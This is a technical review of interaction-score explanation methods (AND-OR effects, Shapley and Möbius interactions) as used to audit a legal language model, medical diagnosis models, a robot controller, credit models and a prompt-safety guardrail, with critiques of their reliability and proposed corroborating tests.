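Exact reconstruction of the masked outputs is possible for every value function, so it doesn't show that the model uses these interactions, although the legal study treats it as a partial guarantee. Even a table of 1,024 random numbers would have an exact AND-OR explanation, because ten phrases allow 2,046 effects and there are only 1,023 differences from the baseline to explain.

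The argument from sparsity is much better. In *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026) tested image classifiers, a model of 3D shapes and language models of up to 14 billion parameters. On average, 10 to 79 effects per input were large enough to matter, depending on the model, out of about 2,000 possible effects for most models. The 100 largest effects reproduced the outputs on all masked inputs with an R² of 0.997. Random outputs can always be explained with at most 1,023 nonzero effects but rarely with only 79, so the short list does reveal something about how these models behave.

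*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Symbolic Concepts* (2023), on which the legal study relies, proves sparsity for models that meet three conditions. Very high-order derivatives must be zero, confidence must rise as more of the input is visible, and confidence must not collapse when parts are masked. Zhang and colleagues use two conditions, which are that the average output must rise steadily and smoothly with the number of visible features. They report that most inputs meet both.

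The same effects also recurred across images and models. In photographs of people with glasses, a list of the 100 most common effects covered 83% of the large effects in a typical image. Pairs of language models shared many of their one- and two-phrase effects.

All this supports the claim that a short list of rules predicts a model's outputs on masked versions of an input. Since the list depends only on outputs, it can't show that the model applies those rules internally. Zhang and colleagues concede that the explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function". *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023), an earlier paper on the same approach, noted that no theory guaranteed that a group with a large effect represented a meaningful concept.

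Some of the sparsity also comes from the method, which learns both the baseline and the AND-OR split to make the effects sparse. The small effects it leaves out can add up. In one case about a fight, SaulLM's 50 largest effects had an average strength of 0.078 and the other 1,998 had an average of 0.005, for totals of about 4 and 10. The small effects may mostly cancel when the method adds them up to predict an output, but the reliable ratio excludes any below the threshold.

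A bigger problem is that the sparsest explanation may not be unique. The fraud alarm that needs two of three signs has at least two exact AND-OR explanations with a total strength of 5, and no exact AND-OR explanation has a lower total. In the table, signs 1 and 2 are relevant and sign 3 is forbidden.

| | First explanation | Second explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Effects | +1 for each pair (AND), −2 for all three signs (AND) | +1 for each sign (AND), −1 for all three signs (AND), −1 for all three signs (OR) |
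| Total strength | 5 | 5 |
| Reliable ratio | 20% | 53% |
| Cancelled share | 80% | 40% |

Both columns describe the same alarm, so neither percentage is a property of the model alone. Exact ties like this one should be rarer in language models because their outputs are less symmetrical, but an auditor could still check how much the ratio varies among explanations that are almost equally sparse.

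High-order effects are also sensitive to noise. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) warns that a little noise in the output can significantly change the extracted interactions, especially for large groups. Computing an ordinary Möbius coefficient for s phrases requires adding and subtracting 2ˢ outputs. If each output has independent noise with standard deviation σ, the coefficient's noise has standard deviation 2σ for a pair and 32σ for all ten phrases. The method therefore includes a step intended to remove this noise.

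### How the scoring rule shapes the ratio

The reliable ratio depends heavily on how many phrases have each label. The assault case has four relevant phrases, two irrelevant and four forbidden. Another worked case, a robbery, has three relevant phrases, seven irrelevant and none forbidden. The next table shows the share of all possible AND groups that the rule would accept in each case, before anyone runs a model.

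| Size of group | Assault case | Robbery case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 phrase | 40% | 30% |
| 2 phrases | 31% | 53% |
| 3 phrases | 17% | 71% |

A model whose effects fell at random on single phrases would score about 40% in the assault case, close to SaulLM's 41.5%, so SaulLM may hardly distinguish Andy's acts from Bob's. Its 81% in the robbery case isn't clearly better, because larger groups pass easily there. To make the ratios comparable, an auditor could shuffle the labels among the phrases many times and report how far the real ratio lies from the shuffled ones.

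The rule also penalises sensible guesses about incomplete texts. Suppose a model's score for assault is 0 when the text mentions neither a bite nor an argument, 0.3 when it mentions only the argument, and 1 when it mentions the bite, with or without the argument. Deleting the argument from the full text does not change the score. The sparsest explanation assigns an AND effect of 0.7 to the bite and an OR effect of 0.3 to the pair. Half of that OR effect goes to the argument, so the rule marks 15% of the strength as unreliable.

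Some of the labels are also debatable. Andy and Bob were co-defendants who had deceived Charlie together, and in many legal systems one person's acts can affect another's liability. Three of the 16 annotators thought "hit" was relevant to Andy's charge, and one thought the same of "death", but the majority-vote labels don't show this disagreement. The rule also doesn't account for the direction of an effect, so the −1.04 for "death" counts fully against the model, even though a death generally makes a simple assault charge less likely.

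The conclusion about who did what has a more basic problem, because the ten phrases in the assault case don't include the names. "Andy" and "Bob" were part of the fixed background, so the study has no score for an interaction between a name and an act. The +0.33 for "bit" counts as reliable, but a model that ignored who did the biting could produce the same score.

The study also found that most of the strength was in small groups of phrases, and argued that this challenges the belief that language models can reason in long chains. This doesn't follow, because a program that adds ten numbers one at a time takes nine steps even though none of the numbers interact. The prompt also required a one-word answer, so the models couldn't write out any reasoning.

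### Changing the victim's occupation

The legal study's most convincing evidence of a flaw in SaulLM comes from changing the victim's job in a robbery case. Two men with a knife rob Andy on his way home. SaulLM answered "Robbery" when Andy was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman, but "Not mentioned" when he was a volunteer or a programmer. The victim's job should make no difference to the charge, and anyone can verify the result by running the model on five complete, readable texts.

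The reliable ratio stayed between about 81% and 84% for all five occupations. One reason is that the annotators labelled the occupation irrelevant rather than forbidden. The group containing the occupation, "a day's work" and "belongings" therefore counted as reliable, because "belongings" was relevant. This group's effect fell from 0.22 for the judge to 0.06 for the volunteer. The study describes interactions with the occupation as important factors in the changed judgment, so part of the bias it was looking for was counted as reliable. Labelling the occupation forbidden would have prevented this.

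The researchers had added occupations to the cases to test for this kind of bias, so the interaction scores didn't lead them to the problem either. The scores might still help find possible biases that researchers don't expect, but this experiment doesn't test that.

A single robbery case also does not show how common the bias is. If "Robbery" was only slightly ahead of "Not mentioned", many harmless edits could also have changed the answer. In another case, changing a lawyer to a programmer turned "Larceny" into "Theft", which may be mostly a change of wording. A fuller test would make the same swap in many cases and compare it with neutral edits, such as changing Wednesday to Thursday. If neutral edits changed the charge in 5% of cases and occupation swaps in 15%, about 100 cases of each kind would be enough to detect the difference.

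### Evidence use in medical diagnosis

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, use ordinary Möbius coefficients more cautiously. They tested five open models, splitting each patient description into six or eight findings, such as a symptom or an item of medical history. The output was the margin by which the model scored one diagnosis above its closest competitor. They used 500 cases from the main dataset, DDXPlus, and 200 from each of two others.

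In their audit, they assume that a large or negative interaction may reflect sound medical reasoning. Evidence for pneumonia should lower the margin for asthma, and two findings that both point to asthma may be partly redundant. Automatic rules therefore only flag suspicious interactions. An interaction counts as a failure only if it persists across changes to the prompt, answer order and masking rule, and clinicians judge it invalid.

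Five medical reviewers examined 130 strong interactions without knowing which model each came from. They judged 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. Of the 40 that showed conflict or cancellation between findings, they judged 36 valid and none invalid. The legal study treated cancellation as a sign of noise and ambiguity, but this result is a good reason to doubt that interpretation, at least in medicine.

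All 11 invalid interactions involved findings that were absent or excluded. For example, "no recent travel" increased a model's support for Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder. Scoring single findings would have revealed none of the 11, and scoring pairs would have revealed four. Scoring groups of up to three findings revealed all 11, but only because the reviewers' sample came from that analysis.

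Human reviewers judged 55% of a separate set of 300 flagged interactions to be real failures, compared with 80% of the 120 that survived every stability check. For the BioMistral model, replacing hidden findings with "not specified" instead of deleting them cut the number of suspicious interactions per case from 1.38 to 0.15. Most of what looked suspicious in BioMistral may therefore have been a side effect of deletion. For Qwen, the number fell only from 2.38 to 2.17.

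Liao and colleagues then removed the suspicious evidence from otherwise complete cases:

| Diagnosis | Evidence removed | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Myasthenia gravis (Qwen) | Family history naming the disease | −9.50 |
| Myasthenia gravis (BioMistral) | Family history naming the disease | −6.13 |
| Inguinal hernia | Skin findings | +2.25 |
| Lupus | Skin findings | −7.50 |

Removing the family history changed BioMistral's top diagnosis but only reduced Qwen's confidence. In the hernia case, removing the skin findings made the model favour hernia more. The scores alone, however, might suggest that the model relied on a rash to diagnose a hernia, because skin findings had strong and medically implausible interactions with abdominal symptoms. The same findings are proper evidence for lupus, which often affects the skin.

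Liao and colleagues call the scores behavioural signals and don't claim to have recovered the models' reasoning. They deliberately reviewed many suspicious items, so their percentages don't show how common such failures are in practice.

Most medical papers that report interaction scores use them more casually. *Machine Learning–Based Prediction of Major Postoperative Complications After Noncardiac Surgery* averages the absolute SHAP interaction values of two tree-based models and displays the 15 predictors with the strongest interactions. Averaging absolute values hides whether a pair is synergistic or redundant. The scores also explain the models' uncalibrated output, not the final probability a doctor would see. *An interpretable machine learning model using routine clinical indicators*, on sepsis in children, makes similar plots and correctly says they describe contributions within the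 fitted model, since they can't show that two blood markers interact in the disease itself.

### A diagnostic model with built-in interactions

Some models have interaction scores as parameters, so the scores don't need to be estimated afterwards. *Shapley Regression for Rare Disease Diagnosis Support* (Alsaidi, Mahlaoui and colleagues, 2026) presents one for APDS, a rare genetic immune disorder. It is a logistic regression with a coefficient for every symptom and every pair of symptoms. The coefficients are exactly the Shapley interaction indices of the learned log-odds function, which has no interactions among three or more symptoms.

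The model's training and test data came from 222 hospital patients, 29 of whom had APDS. The model found 93% of the APDS cases and had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on patients with and without the disease) of 0.941. Ordinary logistic regression found 86% of the cases and had a balanced accuracy of 0.907. Both differences are smaller than the variation between test folds, so they are weak evidence that the interaction terms help.

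Building the scores into the model removes one source of error, because each coefficient describes the model exactly, but the data may still not support the coefficient. The records contained 2,563 different symptoms and other clinical terms, which form almost 3.3 million pairs, but only 29 of the patients had the disease. The training method tends to keep coefficients small, and with so little data this tendency largely determines how the model spreads an effect over related pairs. Alsaidi and colleagues displayed only interactions that were nonzero in at least 70% of the test folds, but this kind of training rarely makes a coefficient exactly zero, so the filter excludes few interactions.

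A clinical expert found many of the patterns plausible. Well-known signs of APDS, such as an enlarged spleen, mostly had negative interactions with other symptoms, which fits the idea that these signs are informative on their own. The review also found a clear artefact, in which "tetanus" predicted APDS because the records mentioned vaccinations.

Even here, the single-feature coefficients are easy to misread. They are Shapley values, which include half of each interaction, although the paper calls them independent contributions. Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) had a negative coefficient and strongly positive interactions with several other terms. If its interactions are positive overall, its effect alone is more negative than its coefficient.

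### Robot control

In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) studied a model that turns camera images, joint readings and a written instruction into robot movements. They divided each task into phases and treated each type of input in each phase, such as the wrist camera during the second phase, as a feature. The output was the chance that the robot would complete the task.

Masking an input early in the task changes where the robot goes, and therefore what its cameras see next, so Kim and Park reran the whole task for each masked input instead of reusing recorded images. This takes a lot of computation. A task with five phases and four types of input has 20 features, and their single-feature scores alone took 2,688 simulated runs per masking rule.

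For each pair of features from different phases, they averaged the discrete derivative over a sample of contexts in which different context sizes were evenly represented. They say this isn't an approximation of the Shapley interaction index, although that index also gives every context size equal weight. They then selected the strongest pairs in 30 simulated tasks and measured them again in 32 new contexts each, which guards against pairs that ranked high by chance. Pairs selected as complementary averaged +0.182, redundant pairs −0.066 and control pairs +0.006.

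They also found that, among pairs with negative interactions, the later input contributed 3.3 times as much to success when the early input was missing. This result is less informative than it sounds. A negative discrete derivative means that the second feature adds more when the first is absent, so selecting such pairs makes an increase likely from the start. The results on new contexts are better evidence, though they come from one model in simulation.

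### Credit, content safety and official use

Lenders often have to give rejected applicants reasons. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) derives candidate reasons from Shapley values for six blocks of related fields. It compares the applicant with people who passed, replacing whole blocks at a time, and treats the block with the largest score as the leading candidate reason. Keeping the fields in a block together avoids some impossible combinations.

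This method doesn't report interactions, but it could do so without any more model runs. Each comparison already runs the model on all 64 combinations of blocks, which is enough to compute every Möbius coefficient. Suppose an applicant could pass by fixing either of two problems. The Shapley values would list both as equal reasons, while the interaction would show that fixing one is enough, which would help the applicant decide what to do next. As with single-feature scores, the lender should confirm this by running the model on the changed application.

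In content safety, *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) uses SHAP as a comparison method, labeling words in a prompt "unsafe" if they score above a threshold. Single-word labels work poorly for a request such as "how do I kill a frozen process", where "process" makes "kill" harmless. A pair score could show this, and so could replacing "process" with "person" and running the classifier again.

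The legal, diagnostic, robot and rare-disease studies are research papers, and none reports that a court, regulator, hospital or AI developer made a decision because of an interaction score. Their results are evidence about what the methods can find, but don't show that anyone has relied on those methods in an official audit.

### What would corroborate a score

An interaction score is most useful for deciding what to test next. The easiest follow-up is to change the real input while keeping it complete and readable. In the assault case, an auditor could swap the names so that Bob bites Charlie and Andy kills him, then ask again what crime Andy committed. The answer should change to a homicide charge if the model tracks who did what, but stay the same if it merely associates weapons with charges. This would test the study's main conclusion far more directly than the 41.5% figure does.

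As a second check, an auditor could predict outputs before seeing them. The methods in the legal study and in the work of Zhang and colleagues use all the masked inputs to find the effects, so a close fit on those inputs is expected. An auditor could instead fit the effects to half of the masked inputs and predict the outputs for the rest. Predicting the results of new edits, such as replacing the axe with a knife, would be harder and more relevant. If the scores don't predict those results, they still summarise the model's outputs on the masked inputs, but the auditor has no grounds for extending them to other cases.

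Claims about the world need real measurements. Khodagholi and Yousefi found that the input format of their gene-silencing model let it represent any one of the measured interactions, but not all of them at once. The format merged 165 distinct molecules into 90 groups, so only 72 of the 140 predicted interactions could vary independently. Restoring the missing information and retraining hardly improved the predictions. A score near zero may therefore mean that the effect is absent from nature, or only that the model never learned it.

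Claims about a model's internal reasoning require interventions inside the model. For example, an auditor could run the original assault case and the version with the names swapped, record the model's activations in both, and copy the activations at the names from one run into the other. If the charge changes, those activations carry information about who did what, and the model uses it. Copying activations from unrelated words would serve as a control.

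Butler and colleagues' attention-head experiments come closest to this among studies of interaction scores, but switching heads off doesn't reveal what information they carry. Copying activations between two carefully matched cases can narrow that down, and an interaction score could help the auditor choose which cases to match.
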